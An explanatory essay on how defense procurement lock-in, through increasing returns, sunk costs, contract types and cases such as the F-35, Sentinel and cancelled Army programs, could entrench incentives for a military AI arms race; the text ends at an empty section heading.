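# How Defense Procurement Lock-In Could Entrench AI Arms Race Incentives

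## What is procurement lock-in, and how could it feed an AI arms race?

Lock-in is a state in which past choices make changing course so costly that the choice persists even when a better one exists. Procurement lock-in is the same condition in government buying: an agency keeps paying for a product, or for a kind of product, because stopping would cost too much time or money. Militaries have long had this problem with aircraft and ships. They now also buy artificial intelligence from commercial firms, and some researchers fear that these purchases will create groups with a stake in continued military competition over AI. The fear amounts to a chain of four links:

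1. A military buys commercial AI and comes to depend on it.
2. The purchase creates people and firms who gain from its continuation.
3. Those people and firms oppose limits on military AI.
4. Rival states respond, and deployment speeds up on all sides.

An arms race is a contest in which two or more rivals expand or improve their weapons at an unusual pace, each largely in reaction to the others. A country that buys more weapons because its factories need work is building up its arms, but there is no arms race until a rival responds. Arms control means agreed or self-imposed limits on developing, holding or using weapons. It includes treaties and rules a government sets for itself, such as one against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

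The best evidence of dependence would be a military losing months of work, or a significant part of its fighting ability, when it tried to give up an AI system. A quick withdrawal with little loss would be evidence against dependence. Contract renewals are weak evidence, because satisfied customers also renew.

Profits alone would not show that a purchase has created a constituency, meaning a group that gains from a policy and acts politically to keep it. Firms, officers or members of Congress would have to spend money or effort on keeping the program. If suppliers earned so little from the military that they would leave without lobbying to stay, the chain from procurement to an arms race would break at this step. Even suppliers that lobby for bigger budgets may have no view on a treaty, so their opposition to limits needs separate evidence. That evidence would be suppliers working against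 a specific limit, and ideally a limit that failed because of them. Suppliers that stayed neutral or asked for limits would be evidence against such opposition.

How rivals respond is the hardest part to test. An analyst would have to find a rival that sped up its own program because of a purchase that would have ended without lock-in. If China would field the same systems on the same schedule whatever contracts the Pentagon signed, then lock-in does not drive the race.

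If each of the four links in this chain had a 70 percent chance of holding, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have only about a 24 percent chance. But lock-in could also feed an arms race more directly, because a program that nobody can stop may alarm rivals even if no supplier ever lobbies against a treaty.

Writers have argued for different parts of this chain. The anthropologist Roberto González, in *Militarising Big Tech* (2023), warns that fusing the technology and defense industries will tie the US economy more closely to wars abroad. Michael Brenes and William Hartung, in the Quincy Institute's *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare* (2024), fear that investors' money will rush AI weapons into service before they are properly tested, though they leave open whether such weapons will deter China or set off an arms race. Toh and Ayoub's *The Business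 of Military AI* (2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that firms have encouraged shortcuts in buying and testing by presenting AI as the difference between winning and losing wars.

Realist scholars of international relations doubt that suppliers matter this much. They think states arm because they fear other states, and that arms firms meet a demand that would exist anyway. Frank Kendall, who ran weapons buying under President Obama, made a related point to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists for *The rise of the military-technology complex*: "When technology provides an advantage in warfare, it's adopted."

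### From Eisenhower's warning to the AI laboratories

The worry is much older than AI. In his farewell address of January 1961, President Dwight Eisenhower warned of the "unwarranted influence" of the military-industrial complex, his name for the combination of large armed forces and a permanent arms industry. In *Beyond the Iron Triangle*, a doctoral thesis on the idea, Salisbury (2024) points to the complex's waste and gaps as signs that nobody designed it, and argues that its effects emerge from many people each following their own incentives. The lock-in argument also doesn't assume that anyone conspired to produce the outcome.

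After the Cold War, the defense industry shrank to a handful of firms. In the fall of 1993, after a dinner at the Pentagon, then deputy secretary of defense William Perry told about two dozen defense executives to prepare for deep and lasting cuts. The industry remembers the evening as the "Last Supper". Mergers followed, with the government's encouragement. By the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' count, more than 75 firms became five within about two decades: Lockheed Martin, RTX, General Dynamics, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. These are the biggest prime contractors, which hold the main contracts for weapon systems, and together they receive about a third of the Pentagon's contract money each year. Supporters of the mergers had promised cheaper weapons, but Brenes and Hartung, in their Quincy Institute brief, found no evidence of those savings.

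Silicon Valley had meanwhile turned to consumers. In April 2015, Defense Secretary Ash Carter went to Stanford University to win it back and announced the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, a new office that would sign contracts with technology firms in months instead of years. The Pentagon was used to being the only buyer, as it is for aircraft carriers, but it was a minor customer to software companies and had to change its terms to attract them.

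Two years later, in April 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven, which applied machine learning to drone and satellite images that human analysts had no time to look at. González puts its projected cost at $70 million. Within eight months the military was using its algorithms in drone missions against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. Maven has since grown into a much broader system for combining intelligence and choosing targets. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029, almost three times what it had budgeted in 2024.

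The AI laboratories came last, in July 2025, when Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025). All four make foundation models, large AI models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. According to The Intercept (2026), prototypes from AI firms became the basis of the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks. In spring 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models, the Pentagon signed further agreements for classified work with Google, OpenAI, Nvidia, SpaceX and others.

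The sums are still small by military standards. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the Pentagon had earmarked just over $5.8 billion for the work of nine notable AI firms in the last fiscal year, less than 1 percent of a budget of nearly $1 trillion.

### Supplier lock-in and program lock-in

Supplier lock-in is dependence on one firm because replacing it would be slow or costly. Program lock-in is commitment to a kind of capability, whichever firm supplies it. A military can have either without the other.

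A defense ministry can be locked into an AI program without being locked into any supplier. For example, a ministry might replace its AI firm every year but still depend on AI to pick targets, because it has let go the analysts who used to do this by hand and plans its operations around more targets than any human staff could produce. To give up AI targeting, it would have to rebuild the old staff and accept a slower war in the meantime.

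Maven is the nearest real case. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it, and Google let its contract lapse. Palantir, Anduril, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic carried on the work, and Maven is now a permanent program. The Army's augmented-reality headset program has a similar history, though its product is worse. Microsoft won the contract, worth up to $22 billion, in 2018 but did not produce an effective prototype, so the Army moved the work to Anduril. According to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, three acquisition efforts over eight years have not yet produced an operational capability. Nearly 10,000 headsets from the first two versions do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage.

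The two cases show that a program can continue after a large supplier leaves. Neither proves program lock-in, since the military may still have wanted the program. Lock-in in the strict sense requires that a better option existed and that the cost of switching ruled it out.

Only program lock-in directly affects arms control, because a limit on a weapon applies no matter who makes it. A government could sign a ban on autonomous weapons only if its forces still knew how to fight without them, whether it had one irreplaceable supplier or ten competing ones. Supplier lock-in matters indirectly, because a firm that the military cannot replace has more influence when it argues for its product.

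The usual remedy for supplier lock-in may therefore do nothing for program lock-in. With its 2026 agreements for classified networks, the Pentagon promised "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock" (quoted in *Pentagon signs deals with seven AI companies for classified military systems*). Interchangeable suppliers would reduce supplier lock-in, but they could well deepen program lock-in, because the capability would survive any one firm's exit and more firms would earn money from it.

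### How the United States buys a weapon

A purchase begins with a requirement, a statement of what the forces need to be able to do. For about two decades, a panel of senior officers called the Joint Requirements Oversight Council had to validate the requirements that the Army, Navy and other services wrote. In 2025 the Department of Defense told the council to stop validating requirements as far as the law permits and left the decision to each service, in a memorandum titled *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities*. The council now ranks the most important operational problems once a year. Bertuca (2026) reports in *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* that the replacement process also ties requirements more directly to funding.

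A requirement does not come with funding. Civilian and military leaders at the Pentagon decide each year which programs to fund, through a budgeting process described in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). The president's budget request then goes to Congress.

The Pentagon then funds a prototype, generally with research and development money. In the traditional process described in *Defense Acquisitions*, a program must pass three reviews. Milestone A starts work on maturing the technology, Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C starts production. A designated official, the milestone decision authority, decides whether the program goes forward. The costliest programs take an average of over 12 years to deliver a capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

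Officials can take faster routes. One aims to finish prototyping or fielding within five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, and several of those made little progress. Another is the other transaction agreement (OT), which covers prototypes and follow-on production and is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Since a change in the law for 2016, a firm whose prototype succeeds under an OT can go straight to production without a new competition. The Pentagon made about 1,700 OT awards in 2019 and 7,400, worth $18 billion, in 2024. When a product takes this route, officials largely choose it at the prototype stage, when they know least about it.

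A successful product may then become a program of record, a long-term military program with its own line of funding in the defense budget. Supporters then no longer have to argue each year for putting the money in, because the default is to keep it unless someone argues for taking it out. Major hardware typically moves from research money to procurement money at Milestone C.

Sustainment covers everything a system needs once the forces are using it, including repairs, spare parts, upgrades and training. The service that operates the system manages most of this work, often for decades. AI needs few spare parts, but it needs fresh data, retraining and a lot of computing power. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 cloud computing contract, worth up to $9 billion, that the Pentagon split among Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon.

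Congress can intervene at any of these stages because it passes one law each year that authorizes programs and another that funds them. For fiscal year 2026, for example, it gave the Virginia-class submarine and the Arleigh Burke-class destroyer more than the Pentagon had requested and the E-2D radar aircraft less, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Congress normally provides the full cost of a weapon in a single year, which leaves the next Congress free to buy no more of them. Congress gives up that freedom mainly through multiyear procurement, in which the government commits to several years of purchases for a lower price per unit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists as one condition that the item must be unlikely to change much over the period. Submarines can meet that condition, but an AI model that its maker replaces every few months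 probably cannot. Multiyear procurement, the firmest commitment in US weapons buying, is therefore probably a poor fit for AI software.

Congress is also deciding how much of its control to give up. The defense act for 2026 puts each group of related programs under a single portfolio acquisition executive. The House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary* presents this change as a way to speed up decisions. The Pentagon would like these executives to move money between programs as needs change. Lawmakers like the new post but hesitate to give it that much freedom over the budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. An executive with that power could end a failing AI program in weeks, or keep one going after Congress had cut it.

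## Why are weapons programs hard to cancel?

GAO reports that the Pentagon plans to invest over $2.4 trillion in its costliest weapon programs. In principle, Congress could end almost any weapons program by leaving it out of one year's budget, yet some continue after their expected cost has nearly doubled. Past spending can make a program hard to stop because it changes what the remaining choices cost. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest and careful, so lobbying, the familiar explanation, is not the only one.

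### Increasing returns

Some technologies become cheaper or more useful as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) modeled buyers choosing between such technologies. He showed that chance events can lock an economy into one of them, possibly the worse one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change the result.

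A small example shows how lock-in happens. Half of the buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 6, and the other half value A at 6 and B at 10. Each purchase adds 1 to the value of the technology chosen, and buyers arrive in random order. Once A happens to be five purchases ahead, even the buyers who prefer B do better with A, because 6 plus 5 is more than 10. From then on everybody buys A, so nobody learns whether B would have become the better technology with the same amount of use.

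Path dependence occurs when early choices raise the benefit of continuing in the same direction. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that it should be at least as common in politics as in markets. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one in two to two in three. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, a single draw changes that chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it could settle at almost any value. If weapons programs behave like this, the choice of a prototype matters more than most later decisions.

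Pierson, drawing on Arthur, lists four conditions that produce increasing returns: large set-up costs, learning, coordination and adaptive expectations. Weapons programs tend to meet all four.

A contractor has to design a weapon, build the tooling and pay for tests before it can deliver anything. Suppose this set-up work costs $10 billion for a new aircraft, and each aircraft then costs $100 million to make. If the military buys 500, the average cost is $120 million each. If it cuts the order to 100, the average rises to $200 million, which makes the aircraft look like bad value. Buying another batch always looks cheap, because the set-up is already paid for and a competitor would have to pay for its own.

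Learning adds to the existing program's advantage. Workers build the hundredth aircraft faster than the first, and pilots and mechanics get better at flying and maintaining the model. Much of what they learn doesn't help with a different aircraft, so any replacement will look worse at first than it would after as many years in service as the existing one.

Coordination effects occur when a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it, or as supporting infrastructure builds up around it. Cars need roads, repair shops and fuel stations, and a fighter jet needs hangars, munitions, simulators and spare parts. Allies who fly the same fighter can share some of these, which gives the next ally a reason to buy it too.

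Adaptive expectations are forecasts that people help make true by acting on them. An air force that expects a new bomber in ten years may stop upgrading its old one, and by then it will have little choice but to take the new one. This can happen before anyone knows whether the new weapon works. An army that expects AI to sort its drone footage might likewise stop training analysts while the software is still unreliable.

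The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that such traps are common, arguing in 1995 that markets avoid most avoidable mistakes. If a product will eventually be better than its rival, investors can make money by supporting it until it catches up. Pierson accepts that this argument has considerable merit for firms choosing products. He thinks it has much less force in politics, where competition is weaker, politicians look less far ahead, institutions favor the status quo, and it is hard to tell which policy caused which result.

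Military procurement has most of these problems. No rival defense department will offer taxpayers a cheaper missile, and decades without a nuclear war do not show whether a smaller arsenal would have prevented one just as well. Pierson allows that models of competition can help explain international relations. A state may discover that its weapons are poor when it faces a better-armed rival, and drop them. But this rivalry pushes the state toward better weapons rather than fewer, so it could end one bad program and still make the arms race harder to leave.

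### The follow-on imperative

Increasing returns can explain why a military finishes a program, but not why it so often starts a similar one. In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, the political scientist James Kurth (1984, first published 1973) proposed a "follow-on imperative": when a production line comes free, the government tends to give it a new order, because otherwise the manufacturer would have to lay off skilled workers whom the military might need later. He also proposed a "bail-out imperative", under which the government uses contracts to support struggling weapons makers.

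Kurth tested these ideas against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations, alongside strategic, bureaucratic and democratic explanations. The two imperatives helped to explain many of the decisions, but he found them distinctly limited as a general theory. They did not easily explain the decision to build MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and strategic and bureaucratic motives seemed more plausible in that case. This exception is a problem for anyone who blames arms races on procurement, because MIRVs were among the most destabilizing weapons of the Cold War.

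The mergers that followed the "Last Supper" are also evidence against the follow-on imperative. The number of companies making fixed-wing military aircraft has fallen from eight to three since 1990, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base*. If the imperative always held, the government would have found work for all eight. But a production line can survive a merger under a new owner, so the fall in the number of firms overstates how many lines the government let close.

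The imperative may be even stronger now, because losing an aircraft maker does more harm when a government has three than when it has eight. Georgetown Law's *A Practical Policy Agenda for the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* argues that the Pentagon, often the only buyer, should have enormous power over prices but loses much of it when only a few firms can supply what it needs.

### Sunk costs and sensible continuation

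A sunk cost is money already spent that can't be recovered. Continuing a program because of its sunk costs is a mistake, but continuing after heavy spending may be sensible for other reasons. Suppose the military has spent $8 billion on a system that will be worth $5 billion once it works. If finishing it will take another $4 billion and an equally good alternative would cost $6 billion from scratch, the military should finish it, because the remaining cost is less than both the system's value and the price of the alternative.

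| Choice today | Cost from now on | Value | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the system | $4 billion | $5 billion | gain of $1 billion |
| Start the alternative | $6 billion | $5 billion | loss of $1 billion |
| Stop and buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The table omits the $8 billion because it cannot be recovered in any of the three cases. Finishing is the right choice, but the program should never have begun, since it will have cost $12 billion in total and produced something worth $5 billion.

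Past spending matters only because it has reduced the remaining work to $4 billion. Pierson makes the same distinction in a footnote, writing that economists treat sunk costs as irrelevant to current choices, but that under path dependence earlier investments continue to produce benefits. Here the benefit is a head start of $2 billion over the alternative. If the alternative were worth $6.5 billion, it would still bring a net gain of only half a billion, and a careful official would stay with the worse system. Lock-in can therefore occur without anyone making an error after the program begins.

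If finishing would instead cost $5.5 billion, the military should stop, because it would be paying more than the $5 billion the result is worth. An official who continues so as not to "waste" the first $8 billion commits the sunk-cost error and increases the loss from $8 billion to $8.5 billion.

Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart, because both lead to more funding and the difference lies in what officials expected the remaining work to cost. Those expectations may also be wrong repeatedly. If the military pays the $4 billion and then learns that the system needs another $4 billion, finishing is still worth it by the same arithmetic. A program could go through this several times, so that a series of sensible decisions produces a terrible result. The supplier has little reason to prevent these overruns under a cost-plus contract, which reimburses its allowable costs and adds a fee.

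### Two programs that survived

Congress has tried to interrupt this pattern with the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which compares a program's cost per unit with an agreed baseline. A rise of 15 percent counts as a breach and a rise of 25 percent as a critical breach, according to Arms Control Today's *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*. DoD News' *Department of Defense announces results of Sentinel Nunn-McCurdy Review* explains that after a critical breach, the Pentagon must end the program unless its under secretary for acquisition certifies to Congress that the program meets certain criteria. This reverses the usual default, which is to keep funding a program of record. A smaller order alone can also cause a breach. If the military cut its order for the imaginary aircraft described earlier from 500 to 100, the cost of each one would rise by 67 percent, which is a critical breach.

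The F-35, a stealth fighter made by Lockheed Martin, had a critical breach in 2010. The Pentagon certified the program, withdrew its Milestone B approval for engineering development, and restored that approval in 2012. By 2010 Lockheed was building aircraft while testing continued. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all planned to fly the F-35, and several allied governments had helped pay for its development. All four sources of increasing returns favored continuing the program.

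Sentinel, a more puzzling case, is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which entered service more than 50 years ago. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) gives its original expected cost as about $77.7 billion. By January 2024, when the Air Force reported a critical breach, the projected cost had risen to about $160 billion.

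In July 2024 William LaPlante, then the under secretary for acquisition, certified that Sentinel should continue. The Pentagon's review put the cost of a "reasonably modified" program at $140.9 billion, 81 percent above the earlier estimate, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. That figure excludes the missile's new warhead, which Arms Control Today says will cost another $15.9 billion. The Pentagon also revoked Sentinel's Milestone B approval and told the Air Force to restructure the program.

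Officials blame the overrun on the construction work, not the missile. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure but found it too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025, the Air Force decided to dig new silos. It now plans 450, and up to 120 may go on land it would have to buy. Altogether, GAO counts more than 600 facilities across five states that need replacing.

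Reusing the existing silos would have been a clear example of a coordination effect, because it would have made a new silo-based missile cheaper. The program continued even after much of that saving disappeared, so increasing returns cannot fully explain why it survived.

The requirement behind the program is a more likely reason it survived. LaPlante had to certify, among other things, that Sentinel was essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would provide what the Department of Defense called "acceptable capability to meet the joint requirements". Under a test like this, the requirement is fixed. If it calls for a certain number of land-based missiles, a smaller force fails however much money it would save. The Pentagon released no public report of the review, so outsiders cannot see which alternatives it considered or why it rejected them.

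Sentinel fits the follow-on imperative only loosely. Boeing built the Minuteman, so by Kurth's argument, the order for its replacement should have gone to Boeing. Instead, the main supplier changed while the capability continued in a new generation, which looks more like program lock-in than supplier lock-in.

On December 5, 2026, almost two and a half years after the certification, Sentinel still had no new Milestone B approval, although an official said it was near (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*). In February, a program official told reporters that the Air Force was still working out the cost (Defense One, 2026), and new figures were still not ready in September (Aviation Week, *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*). The Air Force had earlier estimated the cost at $141 billion or more, and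 GAO considers the actual cost uncertain.

The schedule is also in dispute. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the program expects its first flight tests in 2027. According to Military Times (2026), GAO put the date at March 2028, about four years late, and warned that the software was behind. The Air Force hopes for an initial capability in the early 2030s instead of 2029, and it will have to keep the Minuteman III running longer than planned. Supporters can cite the Minuteman's age as a reason to hurry, though skeptics can reply that if the old missile can last through these delays, the Pentagon has some time to reconsider.

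### Four programs that did not

Defense secretaries have cancelled large programs too. McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won the contract for the A-12, a stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers, in January 1988. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled it in January 1991, before the plane had flown, because he said nobody could tell him what it would cost. The two companies sued, and a court dismissed the case only after 23 years, as Hasik noted for the Atlantic Council. A long legal fight adds to switching costs, which are the money, time and lost performance involved in replacing a supplier or system.

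The other three were Army programs. Donald Rumsfeld cancelled the Crusader, a mobile howitzer, in 2002. Work on the Comanche, a stealthy scout helicopter, ended in 2004 after more than two decades. In 2009 Robert Gates cancelled Future Combat Systems, a plan for a family of armored vehicles, drones and sensors on a shared network.

| Program | Outcome | Stage at the time | What the forces already had |
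|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 | Continued after 2010 review | Early production | Older fighters |
| Sentinel | Continued after 2024 review | Development | Minuteman III |
| A-12 | Cancelled in 1991 | Development, not yet flown | Older carrier aircraft |
| Crusader | Cancelled in 2002 | Prototype | Paladin howitzer |
| Comanche | Cancelled in 2004 | Flying prototypes | Apache and Kiowa helicopters |
| Future Combat Systems | Cancelled in 2009 | Development | Existing tanks and armored vehicles |

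All four cancelled programs ended before production, as increasing returns would predict. But Sentinel had not reached production either, and in 2024 it was at an earlier stage than the Comanche had been in 2004. A program's stage alone therefore can't explain why those four were cancelled and Sentinel was not.

Whether the military has an acceptable alternative better explains which programs get cancelled. The Army could keep using the Paladin and its existing helicopters, and it put the money it saved on the Comanche into other aircraft. The Minuteman III, by contrast, is well past its expected service life. But the people who decide whether an old weapon is still acceptable are often the ones who want the new one, which weakens this explanation. It also fits the F-35 less well, since the services could have bought more of their older fighters. If the forces keep the staff and skills to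 work without a military AI system, a later defense secretary can cancel it much as Rumsfeld cancelled the Crusader.

Support from the armed service that ordered a weapon did not always save it. The Army proposed ending the Comanche, but it wanted to keep the Crusader and Future Combat Systems, and the defense secretary overruled it both times. The spread of jobs also does not clearly distinguish the canceled programs from those that survived. Members of Congress from Oklahoma, where the contractor planned to assemble the Crusader, fought hard for it and lost.

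The Pentagon made these four decisions to get better weapons for its money, not to control arms, and in most cases it kept looking for those weapons. Soon after Future Combat Systems ended, the Army began another program to replace its armored vehicles. The cancellations are therefore good evidence that the United States can abandon a particular product, but much weaker evidence that it can give up a kind of capability.

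Six famous programs are a poor sample because both sides choose their examples by outcome. Critics of the Pentagon cite the F-35 and Sentinel because they survived enormous overruns, and anyone who wants to prove that cancellation is possible can cite the other four. A fairer test would take every program that ever had a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach and count how many were canceled. Even this would miss programs that officials dropped before their costs had risen by 25 percent, and a high survival rate would not prove lock-in, because some of the survivors would have been worth finishing.

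## How do contract types change what suppliers want?

The way a government pays its suppliers affects how hard they resist cancellation, because a firm that loses money on a weapon has less reason to fight for it than a firm that profits. Under a cost-plus contract the government pays for overruns, while under a fixed-price contract it pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs. Cost-plus contracts reward firms for overspending, as critics of the arms industry often say, but only indirectly, and the criticism applies only weakly to commercial AI.

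### What a supplier gains from an overrun

Suppose a firm and the Pentagon estimate that developing a new radar will cost $1 billion and agree on a fee of 8 percent of that estimate, or $80 million. The table compares this contract with a fixed-price one for $1.08 billion.

| Actual cost | Cost-plus: government pays | Cost-plus: firm's profit | Fixed price: government pays | Fixed price: firm's profit |
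|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion | $0.98 billion | $80 million | $1.08 billion | $180 million |
| $1.0 billion | $1.08 billion | $80 million | $1.08 billion | $80 million |
| $1.4 billion | $1.48 billion | $80 million | $1.08 billion | loss of $320 million |

Under the cost-plus contract, an overrun of $400 million does not change the firm's profit. If the fee had been 8 percent of the actual cost, the overrun would have raised the profit to $112 million, but Congress has banned contracts of that kind. The ban is in 10 U.S.C. § 3322, which also limits a fixed fee for research and development to 15 percent of the estimated cost. A parallel law for civilian agencies, 41 U.S.C. § 3905, sets the same limit for research and a general limit of 10 percent. The Trump administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for buying, but a regulation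 cannot raise limits set by statute.

Overruns on cost-plus contracts help suppliers indirectly. If the radar's managers found a way to save $100 million, the firm would keep all of it under a fixed-price contract but none of it under a cost-plus contract. If they left the $100 million in a cost-plus budget, it would pay the firm's engineers and part of its overheads, so they have little reason to look for savings.

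A cost-plus contract also encourages optimistic bids. A firm that privately expects the radar to cost $1.4 billion can still bid $1 billion. It gives up $32 million in fee but may win decades of work. *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, a study of US defense contracts in the American Economic Review, examines what happens when more firms bid, using a rule that requires agencies to publicize certain contracts. Prices at award fell, but overruns and delays got worse. Optimistic bidding would produce this pattern, but so could less capable firms winning more often.

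The third benefit is a higher profit on the next order. When the Pentagon buys from a single supplier, the two sides negotiate a price based on the expected cost, which they estimate largely from past costs. Acquisition Talk's *What profits should we be willing to pay defense firms?* (2019) points out that a contractor that negotiates a cost twice as high earns twice the profit. If an aircraft costs $100 million to build and the agreed profit is 10 percent, the firm earns $10 million on each one. If sloppy work raises the recorded cost to $130 million, the firm can expect $13 million on each aircraft in the next batch. The ban on percentage-of-cost contracts does not prevent this, because the profit is based on the estimated cost rather than the actual cost.

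A cost-plus supplier has little to fear from an overrun unless it leads to cancellation. The supplier therefore has a strong interest in keeping the program going but only a weak interest in running it well.

### Fixed prices have costs too

Executive Order 14402 has made fixed price the "default and preferred contract type" across the federal government. According to the National Law Review's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Implements Fixed-Price Contracting Preference Under FAR Part 16* (2026), officials who want another type must justify it in writing and, above certain amounts, get the agency head's approval. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* lists exceptions for research and development and for pre-production work on major systems, so cost-plus contracts can continue in the phase when costs are hardest to predict.

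There are good reasons for that exception. Fixed prices shift cost risk to contractors, as the consultancy Redstone GCI notes in its summary of the order, and contractors may misjudge that risk badly. In 2011 Boeing agreed to develop the KC-46 refueling tanker under a fixed-price contract, and it has since lost billions of dollars on the program. Taxpayers avoided most of those losses, but the Air Force received its tankers late and with serious defects. Firms that saw this happen may ask for higher prices or decline to bid, which would leave the Pentagon with even fewer suppliers.

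### Profit on production as a prize

In *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989), the economist William Rogerson gave a more general account of what weapons makers want. The Pentagon cannot easily pay for a good idea directly, because it is hard to specify an innovation before anyone has made it. Rogerson argued that the government instead must, and does, reward innovation through unusually high profits on production, which he called prizes. He used stock-market data to estimate the value of these prizes on twelve major aerospace projects and found that they were large.

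*The Mechanisms and Value of Competition* (Dominy, Arnold and colleagues, 2013) explains that firms compete once, for the contract to develop a weapon, and the winner then usually receives a series of fixed-price production contracts without further competition. Suppose the Pentagon pays $110 million each for a first batch of aircraft that cost $100 million each to build, and the firm then finds a way to build them for $85 million. The Pentagon will eventually learn of the saving and ask for a lower price, but it has to negotiate the second batch before it knows the final costs of the first, so the firm keeps the saving on both.

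Rogerson (1992) pointed out in *An Economic Framework for Analyzing DoD Profit Policy* that the government's profit rules do not explicitly mention this reward. His later survey, *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process* (1994), treats the whole buying process as a response to incentive problems, both between the government and its suppliers and within the government.

If Rogerson is right, a firm has more reason to resist an arms control ban after it has won the competition for a weapon than before it has developed one. An early ban would take away only the chance of a prize, while a later ban would take away profits that the firm had spent years working to earn.

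The prize also depends on the government's freedom to stop buying from the firm. Dominy and colleagues stress that the firm earns its reward batch by batch, and that the incentive is only as strong as the Pentagon's ability to withhold the next batch by ending the program, cutting the order or bringing in a second producer. A supplier has much less reason to perform well when nobody can cancel its program, so lock-in would make weapons worse as well as harder to give up.

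### Mergers and the choice of contract

The defense industry's consolidation after the Cold War may have changed the kinds of contracts the Pentagon uses. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, studied defense contracts from 1985 to 2001. Between 1990 and 2000, the five largest contractors' share of contract spending rose from 21.7 to 31.3 percent. A merger could affect some product markets much more than others, depending on how much of each product the merging firms had supplied. Carril and Duggan used these differences to separate the effect of mergers from other changes during the period.

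If two firms that each held 10 percent of a market merged, the share of money awarded without competition or after a single bid would rise by an estimated 7 percentage points, and the share in cost-plus contracts by an estimated 5 points. The same analysis of a merger that regulators had blocked served as a check, and its results supported these findings.

Yet Carril and Duggan found no significant rise in what the Pentagon paid. Relative spending fell in the markets that the mergers affected most, and costs on major weapons programs did not diverge between firms that merged and firms that didn't. They infer that the government's power as the main, and sometimes only, buyer kept suppliers from exploiting their stronger position. This is evidence against the claim that consolidation makes weapons more expensive, at least up to 2001.

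The protection may be missing in AI, because Google and Microsoft would survive losing the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon's bargaining power when buying software depends more on having several firms to choose from.

### How AI firms earn money from the military

Companies mostly sell commercial AI through licenses, subscriptions, fixed-price contracts or other transaction agreements (OTs), and they have largely paid for its development themselves. The Pentagon therefore has few costs to reimburse, so the cost-plus argument applies mainly to AI that a contractor develops as part of a new aircraft or missile.

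In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. He found that they considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its traditional contracts, and that they wanted agreements they could negotiate, sign quickly and adapt as the software changed.

A software firm may bid low to win a customer that would later find it expensive to switch. Suppose two firms offer equally good software for $20 million a year, and switching from one to the other would cost the military $30 million. On a three-year renewal, the current supplier could charge almost $30 million a year and still cost less than switching. That would bring in nearly $30 million extra over the three years, so the firm could afford to give up almost that much to win the customer. In August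 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1. Such offers could be meant to make agencies dependent, though firms also commonly use free trials to sell software that customers do not yet trust.

After the first sale, a supplier's income depends on how it charges. An aircraft maker cannot sell another jet unless Congress funds it. An AI firm that charges by the user or by the amount of computing can earn more whenever officers give its software a new task, without another vote in Congress as long as the money lasts. Any rule that forbids a use therefore limits what the firm can earn. A flat subscription reverses the incentive, at least until the next renewal, because heavy use only adds to the supplier's computing bill. Pricing terms could thus affect how much an AI firm minds limits on military use, and outsiders often cannot see those terms.

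Data can also tie a military to its supplier. Toh and Ayoub note that other transaction agreements (OTs) give contractors more leeway to keep the intellectual property in technology that the government paid them to develop. If only one firm's software can read the military's labeled images and past decisions, every competitor's bid must include the cost of converting them.

### From prototype to production

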